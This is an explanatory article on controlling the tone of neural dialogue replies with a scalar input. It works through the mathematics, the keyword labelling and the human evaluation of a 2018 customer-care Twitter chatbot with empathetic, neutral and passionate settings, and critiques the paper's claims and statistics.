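# Controlling the tone of neural dialogue generation with a scalar indicator: methods and limits

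## How a dialogue model writes a reply, and what it means to give it a tone

In neural dialogue generation, a neural network writes the next turn of a conversation word by word, based on the previous turns. Tone control adds a second input, a value that represents the tone of the reply, so that the same message should get a sympathetic answer under one value and an enthusiastic answer under another. The value may be a category such as "sad" or a single number, called a scalar indicator. A customer-care chatbot from 2018 used a very simple indicator, with −1 for empathetic, 0 for neutral and +1 for passionate replies.

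The effect a scalar indicator can have depends on the network that receives it. Early work nearly always used an encoder-decoder model, also known as a sequence-to-sequence or seq2seq model, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output. The design came from machine translation. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used it to translate English sentences into French, and *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced a closely related network under the name still in use. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained the same kind of network on helpdesk chats and film subtitles, with the earlier turns as input and the reply as output.

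### From message to reply

*Touch Your Heart* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2018), the paper on the customer-care chatbot, pairs a complaint to an airline, "My flight is delayed again!", with the reply "I know delays are frustrating."

The encoder reads the complaint one word at a time. It swaps each word for its embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns during training and that ends up similar for words with similar uses. Then it updates its hidden state, a second list of numbers that works as a running memory. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the update for the simplest recurrent network:

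hᵢ = g(U hᵢ₋₁ + W eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of the current word, hᵢ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous word, U and W are tables of learned weights, and g is a fixed non-linear function. After the last word, the hidden state summarizes the whole message. In the translation model of Sutskever and colleagues, this summary contained 8,000 numbers. Their network, like most that followed, used a more complex recurrent unit called the LSTM, which has gates that control how much of the old memory it keeps at each step.

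The decoder starts from the summary. At every step it combines its own previous hidden state with the embedding of the word it has just written, and computes a score for each word in the vocabulary. A softmax function (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities. Once the reply has reached "I know delays are", most of the probability might sit on "frustrating", "annoying" and a few others. The decoder picks one, takes it as the next input, and carries on until it picks a special end symbol. The probability of a whole reply Y to a message X is therefore a product over its words:

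P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

A single summary is a bottleneck for long messages, so many later models add attention, which gives the decoder a new weighted average of all the encoder's hidden states at each step.

Training requires only messages and the replies people gave to them. At each position, the network receives the true preceding words, even if it would have predicted different ones. The training program then computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the true next word. If the network gave "frustrating" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.9, it would be 0.11. The program then slightly adjusts all the weights and embeddings to lower the average loss. This loss does not directly reward kindness or consistency. Vinyals and Le conceded that next-word prediction does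 not capture what people are trying to achieve in conversation.

Decoding, the choice of words from the model's probabilities, can be done in several ways. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word each time, and sampling draws a word at random in proportion to its probability. Beam search keeps the B most probable unfinished sentences at each step and extends them all. In translation, Sutskever and colleagues got most of the benefit of beam search with a beam of two. The method works less well for dialogue, because the most probable reply to almost anything is something like "I don't know".

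### Why nobody can ask a plain model for a tone

When Vinyals and Le asked their trained model what its job was, it answered that it was a lawyer, but when they asked what it did, it answered that it was a doctor. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) asked a plain model where it lived in three different ways and got the answers Los Angeles, Madrid and England. They traced this inconsistency to the training data. A model that learns from millions of people and then picks the most likely reply gives a "consensus response", which can differ between two phrasings of the same question.

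Tone has the same problem. Some agents meet a late flight with an apology, some with cheer and some with a request for the booking number. If t stands for the tone, then by the ordinary rules of probability

P(Y | X) = Σₜ P(t | X) · P(Y | X, t)

A plain model learns the left-hand side, a blend whose proportions, P(t | X), come from the training conversations. The model has no input that lets an operator change them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Emotional Chatting Machine* by requesting replies in six emotion categories. A plain encoder-decoder model produced the requested emotion 17.9% of the time, while random guessing would do so one time in six, or 16.7%.

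The remedy is to learn the separate ingredients instead of the blend. On paper the change is tiny, since the tone simply joins the message behind the bar in every factor:

P(Y | X, t) = P(y₁ | X, t) × P(y₂ | y₁, X, t) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X, t)

The variable t is called a control variable, and this kind of training is called conditional training. The practical difficulty is that every training reply needs a tone label. With millions of replies, researchers usually leave the labelling to a keyword list or a classifier. The network then learns whatever pattern connects the labels to the wording. If the labels were random, it would do best to ignore t. If a label were given to every reply containing "sorry", the corresponding value of t would come to mean roughly "write like the replies that contain *sorry*", and those replies may not be empathetic.

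### The speaker vector

Tone conditioning developed directly from a method for making a dialogue model stick to one character. Li and colleagues gave each speaker in the training data a vector of the same length as a word embedding. The decoder receives this vector at every step, along with the previous hidden state and the previous word, so the speaker's influence cannot fade as the reply gets longer. The only change to the equations is that the decoder's table of weights grows by half to fit the third input.

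The speaker vectors start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network to reduce prediction errors on each speaker's replies. No one specifies what the vectors should contain. Speakers who answer alike end up with vectors that are close together, so the model can infer answers that a speaker never gave. If two people both sound British but only one has said that they live in the UK, the model becomes more likely to give that answer for the other as well.

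The training set held 24.7 million short Twitter exchanges, with replies from 74,003 people. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, fell from 47.2 to 42.2. Li and colleagues also had human judges compare the speaker model with a plain one on 24 pairs of questions that should get matching answers, such as country and city of residence. Excluding ties, the judges found the speaker model at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7% of cases. Li and colleagues call the gains "not spectacular", and one of the two sample speakers in their paper still gives conflicting answers about age and college major.

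This model's speaker labels come with the data because Twitter records who wrote each tweet, but nobody records a tweet's tone. A speaker vector also changes what a reply says as readily as how it says it. When asked about dinner, one simulated user said it had spaghetti bolognese and another said pizza. Such differences are the purpose of a persona, but they are a problem for tone control, because an angry customer should get the same facts in a warm reply as in a neutral one, and conditioning alone does not separate content from tone.

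Li and colleagues left mood and emotion to future work, and others soon took them up. Zhou and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both cite the speaker vector as the model for their own tone inputs.

### What a tone looks like inside the network, and where it goes in

The simplest way to represent tone is with a single number. When the decoder receives one extra number t, its table of weights gains one column, w, and the tone directly adds t times w to the next hidden state. All possible tones therefore lie on one line, in a fixed order, and t = 0 adds nothing.

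Using a separate learned vector for each category removes the order that a single number imposes. "Sad" and "angry" can then push the network in unrelated directions, which suits emotions better, but there is no obvious way to request an emotion at half strength. The third option is to multiply one vector by a number, so that the vector sets the kind of tone and the number sets its strength. This is mathematically close to using a single number, because if the scaled vector is multiplied directly by a weight matrix, the result is again a number times a fixed column. Systems differ in where this input enters the network and, just as much, in which values of the number were used in training.

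*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) sorts methods of controlled generation into those that train the model further and those that change how a finished model decodes. Training requires labelled data, must be repeated for every new attribute, and may reduce the model's general fluency. The simplest decoding method is weighted decoding, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a bonus to the scores of certain words, such as affectionate ones, just before the softmax.

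A third place to introduce tone is inside the network, in its activations. An activation is a value that a layer computes for the current text, whereas a weight stays the same from one text to the next. The recurrent networks of 2016 to 2019 read one word at a time and compressed everything they had read into a hidden state. Today's language models are transformers, which use attention to draw directly on all the earlier words, and they have usually learned from trillions of words of general text before anyone trains them to converse.

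Researchers can edit a model's activations while it writes. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) surveys methods that include adding style vectors for sentiment, emotion or manner of writing to the activations of the hidden layers. Vectors used this way are called steering vectors. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) observe in *In-Distribution Steering* that adding them at a fixed strength tends to give either too little control or less coherent text.

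These families overlap. *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025) classifies plug-and-play language models as a decoding method, although they work by adjusting activations with the help of a small classifier. Most people who want a friendlier answer today ask for one in the prompt, which is also a form of conditioning. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a model answers a prompt by predicting likely next words given everything in it, so the written request takes the place of the number used in older systems. Prompting is easy but somewhat unreliable, since models sometimes don't follow the instruction.

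### How researchers score the replies

A tone-controlled model can fail in two ways, by missing the tone or by spoiling the reply, and each needs its own measure.

Appropriateness covers the second failure. Hu and colleagues call a reply appropriate if it is on the same topic as the request and makes sense as a response to it. Zhou and colleagues use a similar rating from 0 to 2, called "content", and also require that a human could plausibly have written the reply. Neither definition requires the reply to solve the customer's problem, which Hu and colleagues rate separately as helpfulness.

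Perplexity can be calculated without human raters. It is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss per word, so an average loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better, but scores are comparable only when the test text and vocabulary are the same. The plain model of Li and colleagues scored 47.2 on Twitter and 27.3 on sitcom scripts, a difference they attribute to Twitter being noisier. A model with low perplexity predicts other people's replies well, but the replies it writes may still be dull.

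Li and colleagues also relied on BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a generated reply shares with a reference reply, and cited evidence that it tracks human judgment. A year later, Zhou and colleagues dropped BLEU, citing evidence that its scores hardly match human judgment.

Tone accuracy by classifier is the share of generated replies that an automatic classifier puts in the requested category. It is easy to compute but rather circular. The classifier of Zhou and colleagues agreed with human labels on only 62.3% of test sentences, and it had also labelled the training replies, so a model that reproduced its mistakes would score well.

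Human ratings are also limited because people disagree. Fleiss' kappa measures how far raters who sort replies into categories agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The three annotators of Zhou and colleagues reached 0.757 on emotion but 0.441 on content, so whether a reply fits the message was harder to agree on. For ratings on a scale, Hu and colleagues report an intra-class correlation of 0.56 to 0.87. This is roughly the share of the variation in the averaged ratings that comes from real differences between replies rather than disagreement among raters. Because it describes the average of five people's ratings, while kappa describes individual raters, an intra-class correlation of 0.56 is weaker evidence of agreement than a kappa of 0.56.

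## The customer-care chatbot with a tone input of −1, 0 or +1

Hu and colleagues, from the University of Rochester and IBM Research, presented their chatbot in April 2018 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. It answers customers' complaints, questions and praise on Twitter, and can reply to each tweet in an empathetic, neutral or passionate tone. By empathy they mean an understanding "that involves emotional resonance", and by passion "showing enthusiasm and interest". They chose empathy and passion from eight tones because a regression analysis suggested that these two benefit customers most.

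*A New Chatbot for Customer Service on Social Media* (2017) describes an earlier chatbot from IBM researchers, which had no tone input and learned from nearly a million Twitter conversations with more than 60 brands. The new system keeps the standard encoder-decoder model and adds an input with three possible values, which Hu and colleagues call an "indicator bit". Assigning these values to the replies was harder than changing the model, because there were well over a million replies, too many for people to read.

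### Ten months of customer-care tweets

Hu and colleagues picked 62 brands, including Apple, HP, JetBlue, Southwest, Walmart and Target, from several industries and looked up their customer-care accounts by hand. They downloaded every tweet these accounts sent between 1 August 2016 and 1 June 2017. A reply on Twitter carries the ID of the tweet it answers, so they could trace each conversation back to its first tweet. This gave them 3.5 million tweets by customers and agents.

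The training data includes only conversations that a customer opened and in which one customer and one agent took strict turns. Of these more than 1.5 million conversations, 87.6% consist of one request and one reply. Going by the totals, the others average fewer than five tweets each. The chatbot therefore learned mostly from first replies, and many of its own replies read like an agent's first response to a complaint, such as a greeting or a request to continue by direct message.

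In a longer conversation, each agent reply forms a separate training pair. The encoder receives the latest request and all earlier messages from both parties, and the decoder is trained to generate the reply. The researchers deleted mentions and hashtags and replaced numbers and web addresses with placeholders, so the chatbot's replies sometimes direct customers to contact a team at "«number»".

### From 500 rated conversations to 47 keywords

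Hu and colleagues had human tone ratings for only 500 conversations, with five crowdworkers rating the strength of each tone in each tweet from 0 to 3. Hu and colleagues used these ratings to find words that indicate a tone, then used those words to label the rest of the data.

To find the empathetic words, Hu and colleagues split the agents' replies in the sample into an empathetic and a non-empathetic group by average rating. They then took every word and every two- or three-word sequence that agents had used more than ten times and calculated what share of each reply it made up. They used a t-test to check whether this share differed between the two groups by more than chance would explain. Together with a repeat of the procedure for passion, this produced 28 empathetic and 19 passionate keywords, all single words or symbols. They suspect that the sample was too small for longer phrases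 to qualify.

The sample of passionate tweets may have been very small. The paper puts the cut-off at 3 points and calls this "moderately strong", but 3 was the top score on the raters' scale, so the intended cut-off may be the third step, a score of 2. The passionate ratings had a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far above a mean, implies that no more than about 1.3% of tweets can have averaged 2 or higher. In 500 conversations that is about fifteen tweets at most, including the customers' own. If the published figures are right, the whole passionate list comes from a handful of replies.

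Some of the empathetic keywords clearly express empathy, such as "sorry", "apologize", "frustration", "inconvenience" and "understand". Others are everyday words that agents use when something has gone wrong: "hear", "happened", "details", "aware" and "concerns". The passionate list mixes warm words such as "great", "glad", "wonderful" and "love" with words that express certainty, such as "definitely" and "certainly". It also contains "sure", "directly", the smiley and the exclamation mark.

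The labelling rule marks an agent's reply as empathetic if it contains at least one empathetic keyword, passionate if it contains a passionate keyword, and neutral if it contains neither. The number of keywords and the way the agent uses them make no difference, so "Please send us the details" is labelled empathetic and "Make sure the router is on" is labelled passionate.

Hu and colleagues do not say how they label a reply that contains keywords of both kinds, and such replies cannot be rare. *Courteously Yours* (Golchha, Firdaus and colleagues, 2019), which uses another collection of customer-care tweets, gives "Sorry to hear about the trouble!" as a typical courteous sentence. It has two empathetic keywords and an exclamation mark. A program that checks for empathy first would label it −1 if it stops at the first match, or +1 if the later check overwrites the earlier one.

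The chatbot's output does not show which of these happened. It wrote "I'm sorry to hear that!" to a customer who wanted a refund when the requested tone was passionate. When the requested tone was empathetic, it began its reply to a satisfied customer with "We are glad to hear", which contains the passionate keyword "glad". The choice of rule matters because agents who apologize with an exclamation mark probably write differently from agents who apologize with a full stop, and the rule determines which tone the first group helps to define.

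Hu and colleagues also do not report how many of the replies fell under each label, or how often the rule agreed with the crowdworkers' ratings of the 500 conversations. The second figure would have been easy to calculate, and it would have shown how much of the empathetic class seemed empathetic to readers.

Golchha and colleagues used human labelling at a fairly large scale. They split agents' tweets into sentences, automatically grouped similar sentences into 300 clusters per company, and had three annotators mark which sentences were purely courteous, purely informative or both. Because companies often repeat themselves, this was enough to cover about 200,000 conversations. Removing the courteous parts also gave them two versions of each reply with the same information. The keyword method has no such pairs. Its empathetic and neutral examples are different replies, mostly to different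 customers with different problems, so they differ in content as well as tone.

### Where the number enters

The network is small for its time. Its encoder and decoder are LSTMs with one layer of 512 cells each, whereas Li and colleagues used four layers of 1,000 cells in their model with speaker vectors. The vocabulary has 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 256 numbers.

Take the delayed flight again, with the empathetic reply "I know delays are frustrating." During training, the encoder reads the complaint and turns it into a summary vector h, exactly as it would in a plain model. The tone number t, here −1, joins only at the decoder. The program appends it to the summary and to the embedding of every word of the reply, so that the decoder receives

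h ⊕ t, v(y₁) ⊕ t, v(y₂) ⊕ t, …, v(yₘ) ⊕ t

where v(yᵢ) is the embedding of the i-th word and ⊕ means that one list of numbers is attached to the end of another. Each word thus arrives as 257 numbers instead of 256. (The summary h is longer than a word embedding, so it cannot pass through the same weights as it stands. A working program would have to shrink it or use it as the decoder's starting state, and Hu and colleagues do not say which they did.)

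To generate a reply, an operator supplies the request and a value of t. The decoder writes the reply one word at a time, and the program appends t to each word's embedding before feeding it back in. Hu and colleagues held back 500 pairs from training and ran the request from each pair three times, once with each value of t.

The encoder never receives t, so it encodes the complaint the same way for all three tones, and any difference in tone has to arise in the decoder. A human agent, by contrast, might look for signs of distress in the message when trying to sound sympathetic, or for the order number when trying to be brisk.

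### A shift along one direction

The effect of the extra number follows from the LSTM's equations. An LSTM cell has three gates, each of which takes a value between 0 and 1: an input gate i, a forget gate f and an output gate o. It also computes a candidate l, the new content it might store. At each step, the cell's memory c and hidden state s become

c = f · c₋₁ + i · l

s = o · tanh(c)

where c₋₁ is the memory from the previous step. All four quantities i, f, o and l start out as the same kind of sum, the pre-activation:

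Wv + Us₋₁ + b

Here v is the embedding of the current word, s₋₁ is the previous hidden state, W and U are learned weights, and the bias b is a list of learned constants that do not depend on the input. The gates apply the sigmoid function σ to this sum, which gives values between 0 and 1, and the candidate applies tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1.

Appending t to v gives W its extra column, w, and adds t times that column to the sum:

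Wv + Us₋₁ + b + t·w

The last two terms do not depend on the words, so they can be grouped as (b + t·w), a bias that varies with the tone. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), an article on how networks take in side information, gives the general rule that attaching an extra input before a linear layer is equivalent to adding a bias that depends on that input.

The chatbot therefore amounts to three decoders that share all their weights except for their biases, which are b − w for empathetic, b for neutral and b + w for passionate replies. The reported sizes imply that w has 4 × 512 = 2,048 entries, one for each gate and candidate of each cell, and that the decoder LSTM has 2,048 × (256 + 1 + 512 + 1) parameters, or about 1.58 million. The tone input can change a reply, for example from an apology to a cheerful greeting, only through w, which makes up 0.13% of these parameters. It can also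 shift the bias along only one direction, whereas the speaker vectors of Li and colleagues can shift it in as many independent directions as a word embedding has entries.

Such a shift can still have a large effect. Suppose a gate's pre-activation is 0.4 and its entry in w is 1.5. At −1, 0 and +1 the pre-activation becomes −1.1, 0.4 and 1.9, and the gate opens to 0.25, 0.60 and 0.87. The same shift acts at every word, and the hidden state carries its effects to the next word. Once two tones have produced different first words, the two replies also continue from different text.

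The shift is the same for a message about a lost parcel and one about opening hours, because w does not depend on the message. Its effect varies only because σ and tanh are curved. If the message and the words so far had brought the pre-activation of that gate down to −6, the three tone settings would give gate values of 0.0006, 0.002 and 0.011, so the gate would be practically shut in every case. The network can therefore learn to make the choice between "sorry" and "great" at the start of a reply depend on tone, while tone has almost no effect in the middle of a web address.

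### Whether the values −1, 0 and +1 matter

Hu and colleagues remark that the actual values of t do not affect the model as long as each tone has a different one. We can check this with the bias formula.

Recoding the tone values −1, 0 and +1 as 0, 1 and 2 does not change what the network can represent. The recoding adds w to each bias, and the network can cancel this by learning b − w in place of b. The same holds if the scale is stretched, shifted or reversed, that is, for any change of the form t′ = a·t + c where a is not zero. The network only has to learn w/a in place of w and b − (c/a)·w in place of b.

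Other changes do make a difference. When the tone input is one number, the three biases must lie on a straight line, and the input values fix their order and relative distances, whatever w and b are.

| Values for empathetic, neutral, passionate | Where the biases lie |
|---|---|
| −1, 0, +1 | neutral halfway between the other two |
| 0, 1, 2 | the same |
| +1, 0, −1 | the same |
| −1, 0, +3 | neutral a quarter of the way from empathetic to passionate |
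| −1, +1, 0 | passionate halfway between empathetic and neutral |

The remark holds only for evenly spaced values with neutral in the middle. The usual advice is to number categories only if they have a natural order, like the sizes S, M and L, and otherwise to give each its own input that is either 0 or 1. Whether these tones have a natural order is debatable. One can see them as a scale from sorry to neutral to happy, which fits the keyword lists rather well. But a reply can be sympathetic and enthusiastic at once, and a single number can't represent that, but two separate inputs can.

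Even a change of tone values that is harmless in principle can affect training. Hu and colleagues start all weights at random values between −0.1 and 0.1. If they had used tone values of −100, 0 and +100, the tone would have shifted some pre-activations by nearly 10 before any training, enough to force many gates fully open or shut and slow learning. The values also affect what the network learns from each reply. Training corrects w in proportion to t, so with the published values, neutral replies (t = 0) never change w directly.

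The straight line constrains the pre-activations, not the words the network produces. If tone is the only input, for example, a cell with input gate σ(2t) and candidate tanh(1 − t) stores the product of the two. As t rises, the gate opens while the candidate shrinks, so the stored value is 0.11 at −1, 0.38 at 0 and 0 at +1. The cell reacts most strongly to the neutral setting, although neutral lies exactly between the other two on the line. The network has 512 cells and runs for a dozen or more steps per reply, so it can produce many such effects. The constraint is therefore probably a minor handicap for three fixed tones, though Hu and colleagues did not train a version with separate inputs to measure it.

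An extra layer between the input and the decoder loosens the constraint further. *Neural Response Generation for Customer Service based on Personality Traits* (Herzig, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues, 2017) describes a related IBM model whose inputs are numbers for personality traits such as agreeableness. These numbers pass through 40 sigmoid units, whose outputs go to the decoder. Each unit bends at a different point, so raising one trait moves the decoder's bias along a curve, and the bias at a middle value need not lie between the biases at the two extremes.

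The trait models also differ from the tone chatbot in their training values. Herzig and colleagues used IBM software to estimate the traits of 633 real agents from their tweets, which gives many values between the extremes. They then generated replies with one trait set to 0.1 or 0.9 and the rest to 0.5. Leaving out ties, judges found the high version at least somewhat more expressive of the trait in 61% of cases, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

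Xing and Fernández (2018), in *Automatic Evaluation of Neural Personality-based Chatbots*, went further by testing settings that had not occurred in training. They scaled the trait scores of 13 sitcom characters to the range from −1 to +1 and fed them in through a purely linear layer, so the traits also act as bias shifts, but in five directions instead of one. They invented five extreme personalities, each with one trait near the top of the scale and the others close to the middle. A classifier told the replies apart with an average F1 score (a combined measure of hits and false alarms) of 53%, against 19% by chance. This is evidence that a linear input can produce distinctive replies at new values. It is weaker evidence that those values have the intended effect, since the classifier only had to separate the five personalities and did not check that the agreeable one was agreeable.

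There is no evidence that intermediate values of t produce intermediate tones in this chatbot. An operator could set t to 0.5, and the decoder would run with a bias of b + 0.5w. But every training reply was labelled −1, 0 or +1, and Hu and colleagues tested only those three values. Halving the shift in the bias may not halve the enthusiasm of each reply. It might produce neutral replies to some messages and fully passionate replies to others.

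### The "empathetic" answer to a question about fees

One sample request in Hu and colleagues' paper is "Do you charge overseas transaction fees? If so what is the charge?" With the tone input t at +1, the chatbot replies "Great question!" and points the customer to a page of the bank's website. With t at 0, it refers the customer to the credit card team. With t at −1, it writes "Hi what happened? Anything I can do to help?"

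The customer only wants to know a price, but the reply reads as if someone had reported an accident. It contains the word "happened", which is on the list of empathetic keywords. An agent's reply with this wording would have received the label −1 in training, so the answer is correct by the standard the network learned from.

The other samples follow the same pattern. Hu and colleagues show the three generated replies to each of seven requests. All seven empathetic replies contain a word from the published part of the empathetic list. Every passionate reply contains an exclamation mark, and no other generated reply does. None of the neutral replies contains a published keyword of either kind. The tone setting therefore agrees with the labelling rule in all 21 replies, though Hu and colleagues picked these examples, which may make the system look better than it is.

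This is what training on such labels should produce. The label depends only on the words of the reply, so asking for t = −1 is the same as asking for a reply that contains an empathetic keyword. Leaving aside replies with keywords of both kinds, a perfectly trained model would give

P(Y | X, t = −1) = P(Y | X) / P(K | X) if Y contains an empathetic keyword, and 0 otherwise

where P(K | X) is the probability that an agent's reply to message X contains such a keyword. In other words, the model takes the replies that agents would give to this message anyway, throws out those without a keyword, and scales up the rest.

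How well this works depends on how the keywords are usually used in replies to that kind of message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 100 replies to questions about fees, 80 contain no empathetic keyword, 15 ask for "details" or what "happened", and 5 apologize. Setting t to −1 leaves the last 20, of which 15 are routine questions. If the message were about a delayed flight, most of the replies with a keyword would be real apologies, and the same setting would work as intended. The chatbot's better samples do come from complaints. It tells a customer waiting for a refund "I understand your frustration", and it apologizes for the inconvenience when a shop's website is down.

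Hu and colleagues maintain that their model learns to use the representative words "organically" rather than inserting them by fixed rules. The samples partly support this, since the keywords appear in well-formed sentences that mostly suit the situation. But using "happened" fluently is not the same as showing empathy, and the training loss did not favor sympathetic uses of a keyword over others. Questions like the one about fees are also common. *A New Chatbot for Customer Service on Social Media* found that over 40% of requests were emotional, so more than half may not have been.

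In some settings, asking what happened shows interest. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, count gentle questions about a person's feelings and experiences as one of three ways to express empathy, along with warmth and understanding. They class "What happened?", asked of someone about to have an anxiety attack, as a weak example because it is generic. "Are you feeling alone right now?" would be stronger because it names a feeling. The customer with the fee question has mentioned no feeling or experience that a question could explore.

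Annotators in the study by Golchha and colleagues worked on a very similar reply, which an agent gave to a complaint about a broken connection: "Oh no that's not good. I can help! What is happening with your internet?" They treated the question as the informative part and the two sentences before it as the courteous part, and the paper lists the whole reply as an example of empathy. The keyword rule would instead have labelled it passionate in the training data, because it contains an exclamation mark and none of the published empathetic keywords.

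## How people rated the customer-care chatbot's tones and replies

Before building the chatbot, Hu and colleagues tried to find out which tones help customers. They took 53 tones from research in marketing, communication, linguistics and psychology, and had crowdworkers rate how strongly each appeared in the 500 sample conversations. Principal component analysis, which merges ratings that tend to rise and fall together, reduced the 53 to eight: empathetic, passionate, polite, satisfied, sad, frustrated, anxious and impolite. Workers then rated every tweet from 0 to 3 on each of these eight tones.

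### Agents' tones and customers' moods

The analysis uses every place in the sample where a customer wrote, an agent replied and the customer wrote again. For each tone, Hu and colleagues subtracted the rating of the customer's earlier message from that of the later one and fitted a linear regression:

ΔT = α + β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + … + β₈A₈

ΔT is the change in the customer's tone, and A₁ to A₈ are the ratings of the agent's reply on the eight tones. Each β estimates how much ΔT changes when the rating for that agent tone rises by one point and the other seven stay the same.

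The coefficient for customers' satisfaction was 0.59 for an empathetic agent (p < 0.01), 0.39 for a passionate one (p < 0.05) and only 0.09 for a polite one (p < 0.1). More empathetic replies were also associated with decreases in customers' sadness (−0.25), anxiety (−0.13) and frustration (−0.12), and more passionate replies with a decrease in sadness (−0.15). Empathy and passion were chosen on the basis of these results.

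A whole point of tone is a big step, however. The passionate ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.20 and the empathetic ones 0.44, so a reply one standard deviation above average would go with about 0.08 points more satisfaction for passion and 0.26 for empathy. (These standard deviations cover customers' tweets as well as agents', so the conversion is rough.)

The sample was also smaller than it sounds, because only 12.4% of the conversations in the full data set go beyond one request and one reply. A random 500 should therefore include about 62 in which the customer wrote again. Some of these supply more than one pair of messages, so the total might be about 80, but Hu and colleagues do not give the number. The regression for satisfaction explained 15% of the variation, but eight predictors fitted to so few pairs would explain 10% to 13% on average by chance, even if agents' tones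 had nothing to do with customers' satisfaction.

Even with more data, the coefficients would show association, not cause, because agents do not pick their tones at random. An agent who can solve the problem has good reason to sound cheerful, and the customer may cheer up because of the solution. The regression has no variable for whether the agent solved the problem, although Hu and colleagues suspect that this affects satisfaction more than how agents talk does. Similarly, sad replies were associated with a rise in customers' frustration (0.32), but agents probably sound sad when they have bad news, which frustrates customers whatever the tone.

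The regression also does not adjust for the customer's starting mood. Furious customers have more room to calm down than mildly annoyed ones, and agents probably apologize most warmly to them. Frustration would then fall most after the most empathetic replies even if the empathy had no effect. The regression also leaves out every customer who read the reply and never wrote back. To measure the effect of tone, the researchers would have had to assign tones to replies at random.

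### Four replies to each request

For the main evaluation, Hu and colleagues used the 500 requests they had held back from training. Each request came with four replies in random order: the chatbot's passionate, empathetic and neutral versions, and the one a human agent had sent. Five people rated each reply on four statements, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged their ratings. They recruited 703 native English speakers and discarded the 14.1% who failed a check question. The averaged ratings had moderate to good reliability.

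The four kinds of reply differed on every measure in an analysis of variance. The researchers then compared them in pairs with t-tests.

| Measure | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | passionate and human: no significant difference | 0.33 |
| | passionate above empathetic | < 0.05 |
| | passionate above neutral | < 0.05 |
| | empathetic above neutral | < 0.1 |
| Helpfulness | human above all three generated kinds | < 0.01 |
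| | no significant difference among the generated kinds | not given |
| Passionate level | passionate and human: no significant difference | 0.15 |
| | passionate above empathetic | < 0.01 |
| | empathetic above neutral | < 0.01 |
| Empathetic level | empathetic above all three others | < 0.01 |
| | passionate above human | < 0.1 |
| | passionate above neutral | < 0.01 |
| | human above neutral | < 0.01 |

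The clearest result is that raters noticed the tones. Among the generated replies, they found those written at +1 the most passionate and those written at −1 the most empathetic. The tones were easier for raters to notice than they would be for a customer, because raters had just read definitions and examples of each tone and could compare four replies side by side. Still, changing one number in the decoder's input produced differences that they could see.

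The ratings also show that the three tones do not form a single scale. Although the neutral setting, 0, lies halfway between −1 and +1, raters scored its replies lowest on both empathy and passion. They rated passionate replies as fairly empathetic, and vice versa. The network had evidently learned to treat 0 as the absence of both tones, which its nonlinear gates allow.

Hu and colleagues emphasize their finding that the chatbot seemed more empathetic than human agents. But they had set the chatbot to be empathetic all 500 times, while the agents wrote as they saw fit, and agents on Twitter are often brisk. When a customer swore at the company and threatened to switch to DirecTV, the human agent replied, "Is there anything we can do for you today?" A fairer comparison would have used agents who were told to sound empathetic.

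### As appropriate as a human agent?

According to the paper's abstract, the chatbot's replies are as appropriate as those of human agents. This claim comes from the comparison of passionate and human replies, where p was 0.33. A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference, but one may still exist. If the 500 replies of each kind are treated as independent samples, this result is compatible with a true gap of nearly a fifth of a standard deviation.

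Hu and colleagues compared four kinds of reply, which make six pairs, and applied a Bonferroni correction to compensate for running several tests. This can be done by requiring a p-value six times smaller than usual or by multiplying every p-value by six, and they do not say which they did. If 0.33 is a multiplied value, the original was 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for a difference. The correction reduces the risk of reporting differences that do not exist, but it also makes a finding of "no difference" more likely. An equivalence test would have suited the claim better, because it sets in advance the largest gap that would count as negligible and then checks whether the data rule out a larger one.

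The gap with human replies is probably small, then, but only for the passionate setting. Hu and colleagues report no test of empathetic or neutral replies against human ones, and raters found both less appropriate than the passionate replies. In the results section, they call the lead of empathetic over neutral replies marginal (p < 0.1), but in the discussion they describe both passionate and empathetic replies as "significantly more appropriate" than neutral ones. At the usual 0.05 threshold, only the passionate replies were significantly more appropriate than the neutral ones.

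People rated human agents as more helpful than the chatbot at every tone setting. Hu and colleagues attributed this to the background knowledge that useful advice requires. The chatbot had only the conversation and a tone number as input, and could not look up an account or check for an outage.

These comparisons don't show how much the tone input helped or hurt, because the researchers did not test the same network without it. The neutral setting can't replace that test, because the network learned it from replies that contained no keyword, whereas a network without the tone input would have learned from all the replies. Human agents scored higher on appropriateness than IBM's earlier chatbot, which had no tone input. Hu and colleagues suggest that the passionate tone closed this gap by leaving raters with a better impression. That is possible, but the new system also had more training data.

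### A change of tone also changed the message

In one of the paper's examples, a customer thanks two agents for their help. The chatbot replies "You're welcome!" when the tone is set to passionate, and says it is glad the customer got the help they needed when the tone is set to empathetic. The neutral reply begins "Hi I am happy to help with the billing" and asks for an account or phone number, although the customer has not mentioned a bill.

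The same thing happens, with more at stake, when a customer in Orlando reports that their WiFi is not working. In the empathetic tone, the chatbot replies that the company is working to restore service. In the passionate tone, it replies that the company has already answered the customer's direct message, and in the neutral tone, it asks for an order number. The human agent asked what type of internet connection the customer had. The chatbot had no information about outages or messages, so its statements about them only repeated what agents often write. A company that switched from the neutral tone to the empathetic one to sound kinder would also start telling customers that it was working on repairs.

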